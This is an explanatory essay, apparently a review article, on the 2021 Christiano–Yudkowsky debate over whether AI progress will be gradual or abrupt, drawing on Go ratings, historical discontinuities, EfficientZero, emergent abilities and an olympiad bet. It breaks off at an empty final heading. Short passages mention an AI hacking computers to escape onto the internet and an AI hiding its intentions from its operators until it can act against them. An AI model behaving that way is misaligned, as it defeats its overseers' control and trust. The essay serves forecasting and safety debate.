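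Christiano estimated that Go programs had gained about 200 Elo points a year before AlphaGo. Using DeepMind's figures, he put AlphaZero, a successor that learned by playing against itself, about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 16 years (3,200/200). It had taken about five, so AlphaZero was about 11 years ahead of the earlier trend.

He then reduced his estimate of the lead for two reasons. At least two years of it came from the more powerful hardware that AlphaZero used during games. Self-play also exaggerates rating differences at the top of the scale, since a program can learn to beat its own earlier versions without improving as much against other opponents. This left a lead of seven to nine years, but in a later note he gave his overall best guess as about ten. Earlier that day he had said five or six, and he admitted that ten was a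 lot more.

The size of the jump also depends on which program one measures. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year. A stone is the unit of handicap in Go, and he treated it as a fixed difference in Elo. The first version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui, was four to five stones stronger than the programs of four years earlier, with one of those stones explained by extra hardware. That gain was almost exactly on trend. The jump came from later versions, which added about eight more stones. Christiano saw AlphaGo as a prototype that was still improving fast when it happened to pass the human champions. Very few people had tried hard to build a strong Go program before, and DeepMind put far more engineering into the problem than any earlier team.

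Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure of progress in Go, suspecting that somebody had kept adjusting the measure in hindsight until progress looked predictable. To him, going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years was a huge leap, and he doubted that the 2012 programs had been as strong as their amateur rank implied. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, so nobody could have drawn it to make AlphaGo look ordinary. This defends the old trend line well but doesn't settle how to place AlphaZero on it, and Christiano's own estimates doubled within a day as he changed units and assumptions.

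Chess provides a comparison with Go because many more people had worked on chess. Yudkowsky tentatively expected the chess graph to show a small jump for IBM's Deep Blue in the 1990s and another for DeepMind's programs. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tracks the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018 and reports no point more than ten years ahead of trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, her summary of the project, Grace (2020) calls the chess trend so smooth that a point four years ahead in 2008 stands out. Christiano's explanation roughly predicts smooth progress in chess and a jump in Go, but two games are a small sample. Christiano also thought the chess list needed another entry to show the full effect of neural networks.

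### Aircraft and atomic bombs

Christiano wanted to compare AI with technologies that were economically important. He expected it to develop like computers, semiconductors, cars or solar panels, and said Yudkowsky was in effect predicting that it would develop like nuclear weapons. He asked for another example of a technology whose impact had arrived so abruptly.

Yudkowsky gave the Wright Flyer, the powered aircraft that the Wright brothers flew in 1903, as an example of a jump in capability. Christiano answered that a Flyer was of little use until engineers had made it much better, and that this was why so few people had been trying to build one. By the time aircraft were important, an industry was producing them. Yudkowsky was thinking of AGI as an invention that needs to work only once, while Christiano was thinking of the performance of a large industry. Nate Soares later used the same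 example to describe their difference. In his account, Christiano thought that AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that greatly improved image recognition, was AI's Wright Flyer and that the field was now doing the slow work that leads to airliners, while Yudkowsky thought the essential inventions were still missing.

Christiano accepted that the atomic bomb was the most abrupt case, but thought it still fell well short of what Yudkowsky expected from AGI. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano would like to explain the bomb away too. He said somebody could surely draw a graph, perhaps of destruction per dollar across the whole industry, on which nuclear weapons looked unexceptional.

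According to AI Impacts, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which AI Impacts counts as some 7,000 years of progress at once. But the group found no clear progress in cost per unit of explosive power, although it had little data. Both measures are reasonable, but a general planning a war in 1940 would have wanted to know about the jump in power, and he would have had no warning of it from the cost measure.

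Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that the history of other technologies would be much help in such cases. If someone in 1800 had learned that new physics would one day make it possible to destroy a city with one bomb, the sizes of ships and buildings would not have helped them work out whether it could also destroy the Earth, because that depends on how the bomb works. Rohin Shah replied that history still provides a starting point. If one technology in twenty had produced a jump of that kind, he would start with a probability of 5% and revise it when he learned that the bomb used entirely new physics. He saw nothing about AI that called for a similar revision. Bensinger answered that human intelligence was a reason to revise, since it had already taken over the world once.

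Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy raised a practical difficulty for Bensinger. Many start-ups have a plausible story about the physical facts that will let them transform an industry, and most of them fail. Karnofsky did not see how he could assign more than a 5% probability to a sudden jump in AI on such grounds without assigning as much to each start-up's success. This is a good argument against high confidence in a jump, but it is weaker against Bensinger's narrower claim that the record of past inventions can't show that a jump in AI is almost impossible.

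### How often technologies jump

The AI Impacts study provided the largest body of data available to either side. AI Impacts looked for technologies that might have improved abruptly, chose measures for each, and collected historical figures. It ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. At each point it extended the previous trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and expressed any excess as years of progress on that trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

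The researchers called a discontinuity moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it was worth more. They also judged by eye whether each one was robust, meaning it clearly broke from the earlier trend and was not a stray point in noisy data.

| | All of at least 10 years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
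| Trends containing at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large, robust discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. On average, 14% of the progress in a trend came from such discontinuities. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

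These numbers support Christiano's view if the claim is that most progress is gradual, but they count against the view that big jumps almost never happen. Grace wrote that jumps had turned out to be more common than she had thought. Christiano made a similar concession about world output. He had chosen his test for a fast takeoff, a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, to describe something unprecedented. A reader pointed out that one set of estimates shows two comparable accelerations around the agricultural revolution, though on a much slower scale. Christiano agreed that he had been wrong, but suspected that later revisions to the estimates would make those accelerations less abrupt.

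The study also explains how gradual progress can produce a jump. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest ocean liners averaged by 1909. It would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic, but its range was far too short. Aircraft got faster for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic record. When two British airmen flew across in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the best liner. For military loads, AI Impacts counts this as 351 years of progress at once. Four of the ten events come from trends in transatlantic speed, where a minimum range can hide gradual improvement.

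Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds has the same structure. An ability grows steadily but doesn't affect the outcome people are watching until something else reaches the required level. Christiano can reply that anyone watching aircraft would have seen the jump coming, and Grace makes the same point about missiles, which were gaining speed faster than planes were. To predict a similar jump in AI, then, a forecaster would have to know which component to watch and where its threshold lies.

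The size of a jump depends on the curve fitted to the earlier points. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and fitting a hyperbola to them instead reduces the lead to between 11 and 13 years. In a debate over another survey of technologies, one participant discussing the steam engine readily granted that every invention continues some past trend on some measure over some period. In that form, the claim is too weak to rule anything out. A fair test has to fix the measure and the type of curve before the result is known.

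*Discontinuous progress in technological trends* left out Go, the case that Yudkowsky cared about most. It quotes a list of research projects in which AI Impacts had called recent Go programs a particularly important trend to check, with an adjustment for hardware. The published cases include only two from AI, chess and image recognition, and neither has a ten-year discontinuity. The image-recognition trend before AlexNet covers just two years of competition results. On Christiano's final estimate, AlphaZero would be right at the border of a moderate discontinuity if compared directly with the programs of 2012. Treating the intermediate versions of AlphaGo as separate points would split the jump into smaller ones.

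### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky brought up a new paper that he thought was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI", if its claims were true. The paper, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), presented EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari video games from very little experience. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn more reward.

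EfficientZero builds on DeepMind's MuZero, which learns an internal model of a game and plans by searching through imagined sequences of moves. The researchers made three changes:

- MuZero learns its model only from rewards, estimates of future reward, and the choice of moves, which carry little information about each frame. EfficientZero also compares the internal state it predicted for the next frame with the one it computes when that frame arrives. This gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step.
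- Predicting exactly when a reward will come is hard. In the game Pong, it is easier to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball than to say in which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward over the next several steps.
- When data is scarce, the program has to reuse records of games that it played when it was weaker. The older the record, the fewer of its rewards EfficientZero uses, and it estimates the rest by searching again with its current skills.

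The test, Atari 100k, covers 26 games and allows 100,000 steps in each. Each step lasts four frames, so the program plays for 400,000 frames, or about two hours, rather than the 100,000 frames Yudkowsky described. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human who has also practised for about two hours is 100%. The previous best program was SPR, from a small academic group. The last three rows show the results when the researchers removed one change at a time.

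| Program | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |
| SPR | 70% | 42% |
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| EfficientZero without the check on predicted states | 88% | 34% |
| EfficientZero without the total-reward prediction | 148% | 55% |
| EfficientZero without the correction for old records | 147% | 84% |

DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari program, had reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96%, but with 500 times as much data.

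Shah first read EfficientZero's improvement in score as a factor of 1.7, then saw that it was about 2.7, which he thought was a bigger deal but still not crazy. Yudkowsky considered ratios of scores almost meaningless and wanted to know how much more data the previous best program would need to catch up. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, estimated from a graph that MuZero would need about 760,000 frames to match what EfficientZero reached with 200,000, a factor of 3.8. Christiano suspected the true gain was larger.

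Even so, Christiano did not find the result very surprising. He guessed that the best methods had become about four times as efficient in one recent year and twice as efficient in the next, so another factor of four fitted the pattern. MuZero hadn't held the record on this test or aimed for it. SPR already predicted internal states much as EfficientZero does, but it didn't plan, while MuZero planned but predicted less. Combining the two was likely to help, he argued, and few groups had both the skill and the desire to do it. The published results support him. The check on predicted states contributed most, and Ye and colleagues describe it as quite similar to SPR's.

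Christiano's critics thought the obviousness of the idea was a problem for his view. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, said people had been discussing it since about 2018 and wondered why DeepMind hadn't tried it. Ngo pointed out that DeepMind considered both Atari and learning from little data important steps towards AGI. If Christiano expected smooth progress because people work directly on what leads to AGI, DeepMind's neglect of this test was evidence against him. Christiano replied that mastering Atari in two hours had almost no economic value and little to do with how humans learn. He said he would have changed his mind somewhat if DeepMind had made an effort of similar size in 2020 and failed, because he would then have given a new project only a 10 to 20% chance of making big progress.

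Christiano also objected to scoring a single event. Something he gave a 10% chance will happen fairly often across many benchmarks, and it is evidence for Yudkowsky only if Yudkowsky gave it a higher chance. If Yudkowsky had given a jump a 20% chance on each benchmark, a jump would be one bit of evidence for him, and each benchmark without one would be log₂(0.9/0.8), or about 0.17 bits, for Christiano. About six benchmarks without a jump would cancel one with a jump. Yudkowsky had a fair complaint too. He had earlier posted a graph of record AI results as possible evidence for Christiano, and most of those records also had little commercial value. If EfficientZero didn't count because it had little commercial value, those records shouldn't count much either.

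As with nuclear weapons, the size of the jump depends on the measure. EfficientZero is a large advance in data efficiency, but a smaller one or none in training time. Christiano expected the gain in data efficiency to require extra computing power. *SpeedyZero*, a later paper on making EfficientZero faster, notes that methods like EfficientZero, which learn a model of the game, often take much longer to train than methods that don't.

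### The crowded-field assumption

On 4 November Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view required the work leading to AGI to be in the mainstream, where people were already making money, and not in "a weird corner". Christiano agreed that his view depended on something like this assumption, which had been only partly visible before the exchange.

He argued that when many people work on a problem, they find the easy improvements quickly and the rest come in small steps. He also argued that many people will work on a problem if solving it is worth a lot of money. AGI would be worth an enormous amount, so many people should work on it and progress toward it should be smooth. He ranked fields by how crowded they were, with EfficientZero's field at the bottom, language models in 2016 higher, and language models and computer vision in 2021 at the top. Any field close to transformative AI would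 be far more crowded than these. He said that even the field of language models in 2021 was thousands of times smaller than semiconductors.

He could therefore say that a clever idea from an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view if it led to a big commercial application. He would be truly surprised, for example, if the Atari paper turned out to be crucial to making robots learn. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the same facts. He argued that if civilisation could still, in 2021, neglect a promising line of research for two years, it could also neglect the line that ends in AGI, and a jump there would be as large as jumps in neglected fields usually are.

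AI Impacts had not tested the assumption. In 2020, Grace listed as an open question whether trends jump less when more people work directly on them. One of her findings gives some support to Christiano's view. Trends in product features that are not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. But this finding compares kinds of measure, and nobody counted the people or the money behind each trend.

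A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a field. Yudkowsky asked how surprised Christiano would be if a small company produced really good machine translation in 2022. He couldn't tell whether Christiano would call the field crowded, because many people worked on language models, or uncrowded, because translation earned little. Christiano said he would first need to find out how many people Google had working on translation and how much money it made.

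A reader of the transcripts objected more generally that one can make a field look uncrowded after the fact by defining it narrowly. Very few people were working on heavier-than-air flight in 1903, but quite a few were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships. Start-ups often beat large companies, and afterwards one can always say that their particular problem was uncrowded. After a sudden takeoff, a gradualist could likewise say that AI had been a crowded field but that the technology behind the takeoff had not. The reader also thought the cause might run the other way, with fields attracting many workers because they offer many small, profitable improvements. A crowd would then be evidence about the kind of progress available now, but much weaker evidence that no big discovery remains.

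Christiano answered that the same story could be told about solar panels, fusion or rockets, and that if it were a good guide, abrupt progress would make up a large share of the historical record. He expected that a new technology would usually start out worse than the one it replaces, and that in an important area people would notice it and invest heavily well before it overtook the old one. An observer could then use the two smooth curves to predict roughly when they would cross. Another reader added that scale limits surprises, because no start-up had grown to be worth a trillion dollars within ten years, and an AI that could rival the rest of the world would have to be worth more than that.

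The first reader accepted most of this for commercial products but not for AGI. Much of the delay between an idea and its effect on the market comes from turning the idea into something customers can use. An AI that acts on its own might not need that work and could become dangerous while still in the laboratory, before investors had any reason to invest heavily.

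## Whether smooth measures predict the abilities that matter

In November 2021 the argument spread to public comments on the forum LessWrong, where Christiano wrote that GPT-3 had been much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, supported him with a graph of how well successive language models had predicted the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the earlier trend, which Barnett considered a discontinuity but not a shocking one.

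His graph used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. A model would score 20 if it always narrowed the next word to 20 equally likely options that included the correct one. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. If they take it in base 2 and count characters instead of words, the result is in bits per character. Lower is better on all of these scales.

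### The exchange about GPT-3

Gwern answered that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes him as saying that a model was useful at 0.80 bits per character, largely useless at 0.90 and a toy at 0.95. At those scores, a model gives the correct next character an average probability of about 57%, 54% and 52%, respectively. Nobody could have predicted from these percentages that a model would become useful between 54% and 57%.

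Gwern made the point with an imaginary conversation between a sceptic and a forecaster with a straight line on a graph. The sceptic asks when a model will be able to hack computers and escape onto the internet, how large it must be to learn a new task from a few examples, and how much money a further improvement of 0.01 bits would earn. The forecaster can only extend the line. Gwern suspected that perplexity falls smoothly because it averages over hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which improves quite suddenly.

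Yudkowsky said this was part of why he had trouble betting with Christiano. He thought the questions in Gwern's conversation were the important ones, and he did not know the answers. He compared the gradualist argument to a shell game, in which people point to smooth lines under a jumpy surface and then tell everyone to expect a gradual surface. He accepted that there might be smooth lines underneath even the end of the world. He said someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets could use them to predict when each ability would appear, but nobody has that experience.

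Christiano called the complaint "totally bogus". He was happy to forecast the jobs AI would do, what people would pay for it, and its scores on any existing benchmark, and he said Yudkowsky could propose other measures if those missed what mattered. Yudkowsky replied that he cared about milestones, such as GPT-3 becoming useful from a well-written prompt without further training, and that these are hard to define even after they happen. He asked Christiano to predict the milestones and headlines of the next five years. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky was making a testable prediction himself. If surface abilities improve in jumps, Yudkowsky could name one, predict a jump and offer a bet.

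One commenter replying to Yudkowsky argued that most task scores follow perplexity closely. In a Google paper on chatbots, people judged whether each answer was sensible and specific, and their ratings rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. The commenter conceded that there were exceptions, possibly including arithmetic. Another commenter attributed the arithmetic case to how much larger developers make each new model. The ability may rise along a continuous S-shaped curve, but a single release can land halfway up it.

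Someone else compared language models with Go, where a forecaster could plot the rising Elo ratings of programs and estimate when they would reach the strength of human professionals. Language models had a similar trend but no known threshold to compare it with, and Gwern's questions were about where that threshold lay. Christiano's offer partly addressed this problem, since revenue and test scores are much closer to real effects than perplexity is, but it covered only abilities that people were already selling or testing. Yudkowsky had no better way to locate the thresholds, which is why he could expect jumps without predicting a specific one.

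### How steady improvement produces a jump

Some jumps follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model then completes the task with probability *p*^20.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
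| 70% | 14 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 99% adds fewer than four correct steps on average, but it turns a model that almost always fails the task into one that usually succeeds. Below 80%, an observer would see no progress, because models at 50% and 70% would both normally score zero on a test of 100 such tasks.

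The timing of releases makes the rise look steeper still. If the error rate per step starts at 20% and halves every year, the chance of completing the task rises from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78% over four years. A developer that released a new model every two years would report 1%, 36% and 78%.

A forecaster who knew the error rate, its trend and the number of steps could have predicted all of this, but the prediction is sensitive to each of them. At 95% accuracy per step, a model completes 36% of 20-step tasks and only 5% of 60-step tasks, so someone who misjudges the length of a job will be badly wrong about when AI can do it. Real mistakes are also not independent. If they cluster in the same attempts, more attempts will be free of them, and the success rate will rise less steeply. The formula also doesn't hold for a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes.

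### Abilities that appear with scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) published the most influential collection of such jumps, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, half a year after the LessWrong exchange. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted published results for several families of models against the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). On an emergent task, the score stays near random guessing over a wide range of computing power and then rises well above it. The table gives some of the thresholds at which scores rose.

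| Ability | Model family | Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers by writing out the steps, after training to do so | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10^19 | 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
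| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

The highest of these thresholds is about 28,000 times the lowest, and the loss falls smoothly without showing where any of them lies. Wei and colleagues also plotted scores on the MMLU exam against perplexity for two of DeepMind's model families. The jump looked much the same as it did against computing power, as Gwern had described.

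The test of word meanings had already misled some experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. They proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, later beat chance once it was large enough. This counts modestly against Yudkowsky's expectation that scaling would stall without a new design, because a problem that seemed to require a new component was solved with a larger model. However, success on one vocabulary test is only weak evidence about the deep core of intelligence that he thought was missing.

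The thresholds also moved, so a threshold found in one family of models could be wrong by a large factor for the next. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models could not, perhaps because of better training data. Researchers first found that training a model to follow written instructions helped only at about 68 billion parameters. Another group soon got a similar result with 11 billion, and OpenAI used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model that people preferred to much larger ones.

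### Whether the jumps are a mirage

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Their model works like the 20-step example. Suppose the loss per token (a word or piece of a word) falls smoothly as language models grow. The probability of getting one token right, e^(−loss), then rises smoothly too. A score that requires *L* correct tokens in a row is roughly that probability to the power *L*, so it stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Counting the wrong tokens instead gives a gradual curve. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that tokens are not independent, but the approximation reproduced the shape of the published jumps.

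"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. Four GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones, and the same answers were scored in two ways. When the complete answer had to be correct, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew. When the score counted the changes needed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With many more test questions, the small models did better than chance even under strict scoring, so their earlier scores of zero had partly reflected a test too short to detect rare successes.

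Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring can also create jumps, because it gives full marks if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that moves from 49% to 51% on the correct one goes from no marks to full marks. Its Brier score, which for such questions is based on the squared gap between that probability and 1, would fall only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore the LaMDA models on tasks with reported jumps, the jumps disappeared.

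"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in it appeared under just two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. Finally, the paper creates jumps on purpose through the choice of scoring rule. Small networks that reconstruct photographs improve smoothly with size, but they appear to acquire the skill suddenly if the score counts only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

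The experiments show convincingly that a gradual change in the model can produce a sharp jump in a score, but not that this score is the wrong one to care about. Somebody using a model to add up invoices needs the correct total, and an answer with three of its four digits right is useless to them. Exact match was also a standard way to mark arithmetic, so nobody had picked it in hindsight to produce a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they weren't claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities, and that the best measure may depend on what people want. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

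The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already found, on six emergent tasks, that the loss on the correct answer improved among small models whose scores were flat, but they said this did not let them predict the model size at which scores would rise. Both accounts therefore included a smooth measure, but it remained unclear whether anyone could use it to forecast the jump.

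### Predicting task scores from loss

Researchers have since tried to do this directly. They fit a curve that relates small models' loss on general text to their scores on a task, then extend it to the loss they expect from a large model. In a common version, the score is a constant plus an exponential function of the loss.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or broke through suddenly. This weakens the 2021 reply that most task scores follow perplexity. It doesn't mean that 61% of abilities are discontinuous, because only the sudden breakthroughs are the kind of jump Yudkowsky had in mind.

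Some of the irregularity came from how the experiments were done. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on ten tasks and showed three on which the trends differed. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages could also reverse which training data seemed better for a task. Lourie and colleagues allowed that better methods might eventually make such forecasts reliable.

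When the training data stays the same, the link between loss and ability is much tighter. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports on models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained on repeated text and others on paraphrases of it. On every task, all the models' scores lay on a single curve that moved in one direction with the loss, though such a curve can still contain a steep section. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call the general pattern a "perplexity-capability correspondence". They base it on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their loss is equal, even if their size or architecture differs. But they note that the abilities at a given loss can still be hard to predict.

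This largely settles the 2021 exchange. If Gwern meant that perplexity contains no information about abilities, he was wrong, since two models trained on the same data and with the same perplexity can do the same things. But he was right that nobody can tell from perplexity alone what those things are. To find out, somebody has to train a model to that perplexity and test it, or find a pattern in weaker models that extends that far.

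The smooth trend in loss also depends on the models being well tuned. In the same 2026 study, researchers trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and varied the training settings. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no regular relation between size and loss. The relation was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. This dependence on tuning fits Christiano's view that progress is smooth where many capable people are working.

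Other recent studies try to extract more information from early data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the usual method for reducing a model's performance to one average loss and assuming a fixed S-shaped curve. It instead trains a network on the probabilities a model gives to individual tokens, together with its past task scores, to predict a range of later scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests forecasts of a model's final scores from checkpoints that had used about one-eighteenth of the compute. It also describes work in which a two-parameter formula predicts accuracy from training compute if the model already does better than chance.

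That condition matters a great deal for the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Once a model has begun to succeed at a task, forecasters can extrapolate from its scores, and Christiano's offer to predict benchmark scores looks reasonable. Before then, the score is flat, so there is no trend to fit the formula to. Gwern's questions about hacking and escape were about tasks at this earlier stage. According to the same 2026 paper, Schaeffer and others argued in 2025 that the abilities of the most advanced models remained hard to predict because picking the likeliest answer weakens the link between loss and score. A model's choice depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, so a falling loss on the right answer isn't enough to predict it.

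Training after the main stage also makes forecasting harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that teaching a model to follow instructions, or to give answers people prefer, can shift its scores substantially even if the compute spent on the main stage stays the same. A forecaster who tracks only that compute will miss these changes.

### Forecasting a threshold

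Smooth loss curves are weak evidence for either view of takeoff, because both predicted them. Christiano expected smooth trends generally, and Yudkowsky expected somebody to find smooth lines in hindsight even if the world ended suddenly. The mirage result is weak evidence for the same reason. It shows that a gradually changing quantity underlies some sudden abilities, which Yudkowsky had never denied.

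The value of a partly reliable AI is a better test of the two views. A model that completes 36% of its 20-step tasks is already useful if a person can easily check the result and ask for another attempt. Three independent attempts would give at least one success about 74% of the time. Companies could sell such a model long before it reached 82%, and its revenue would rise fairly gradually, as Christiano expected. But some tasks allow only one attempt, and partial reliability would then have no visible effect. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that does nothing against its operators until it can hide its intentions completely.

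Forecasters can reduce the problem by choosing a measure that moves early. In the example, they could record the success of individual steps, which is visible long before any completed task. They could also measure the length of task that the model completes half the time. Under the same assumptions, that length is about 13 steps at 95% success per step and 69 steps at 99%, and it roughly doubles each time the error rate halves. Time horizons, which researchers developed later, apply the same idea but measure length by the hours a skilled person would need. These measures don't by themselves show when a dangerous ability will arrive. Forecasters must also estimate how many steps the dangerous task takes and how reliably an AI must perform them, and in 2021 neither side had an estimate to bet on.

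## The mathematics olympiad bet and its outcome

Christiano's offer in September to forecast when AI would reach olympiad standard led to nothing at first, but the subject came up again in LessWrong comments in November 2021. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold medals. The score needed for gold changes every year, but it usually takes five complete solutions and sometimes only four. AI researchers had already set the IMO Grand Challenge, which is to build a program that can win gold.

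### How the two men arrived at numbers

Yudkowsky suspected that he was more optimistic than Christiano about automated theorem proving, at least as a technology that could produce amazing demonstrations without making money. He asked Christiano what the technology would still be unable to do in five years. Christiano answered that the olympiad grand challenge was significantly more than five years away. His median guess was that in five years programs would solve 10% of the problems on the olympiad's shortlist, excluding geometry and three-variable inequalities, which are easier for machines.

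Yudkowsky thought the field had a lot of unused potential. He suspected that it lacked one key trick, as Go had before someone combined neural networks with tree search. He said he would not be surprised at all by shocking headlines in 2023, followed by a gold medal in 2024. Christiano put the chance of success in 2024 at about 1%. He soon raised this to perhaps 2%, and gave less than 4% for success by the end of 2025.

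Another commenter pointed out that the pooled forecast on the website Metaculus was about an 8% chance of success by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%, but admitted that he had not looked at how well existing programs performed. He also set aside the official requirement that developers publish their program before the contest, because he was forecasting what AI could do, not what companies would release. Christiano did not care about that requirement either.

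Neither man based his forecast on a trend. Yudkowsky observed that Christiano's doubts didn't seem to come from a graph, and asked what in his model ruled out one shocking headline followed by another a year later. Christiano agreed that there was little to extrapolate. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so spending could still grow by several orders of magnitude, and no good benchmark connected existing programs to olympiad problems. He relied mainly on his sense of how hard the problems were, which dated from his time at the olympiad in 2008.

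He then looked up recent problems and medal thresholds and found that he had underestimated how often four solutions were enough for gold. The 2012 and 2015 contests no longer looked impossible for a machine. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for the harder feat of solving the year's most difficult problem.

### The terms

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the final terms in February 2022, after OpenAI had published new work on formal mathematics. The bet covered the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 and any AI built before the relevant contest. The AI had to work within the time limits of the grand challenge.

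- Gold medal: Christiano gave less than 8%, Yudkowsky more than 16%.
- Hardest problem: Christiano gave less than 4%. Yudkowsky gave no forecast.

To avoid arguments about which problem was hardest, Christiano fixed a rule for choosing it. Problem 6, the last one on the second day, counts as the hardest unless it is geometry, or it is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics. In those cases, problem 3 counts instead. The rule reflects what he expected to be hard for machines. Combinatorics problems often need an idea specific to the problem, while a program can solve much olympiad geometry by routine calculation.

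Readers doubted whether the two forecasts were consistent. One, who had won a silver medal at the olympiad and sat on the jury of a similar contest, thought gold was much more likely than solving the hardest problem, not just twice as likely. A program that solved two geometry problems would have 14 points and could then solve easy problems in other subjects. On the 2015 paper, a specialised program might reach 35 points without being close to solving problem 6. Another reader thought the opposite, because the problem the rule picked might be easy for a machine.

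Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16%, and Christiano invited him to name a higher figure so that each could gain or lose more. After writing the post and emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%. He was also uneasy about defending the more extreme number, and would have preferred to be closer to 50% himself, with Yudkowsky holding the contrarian view.

### What the bet was worth

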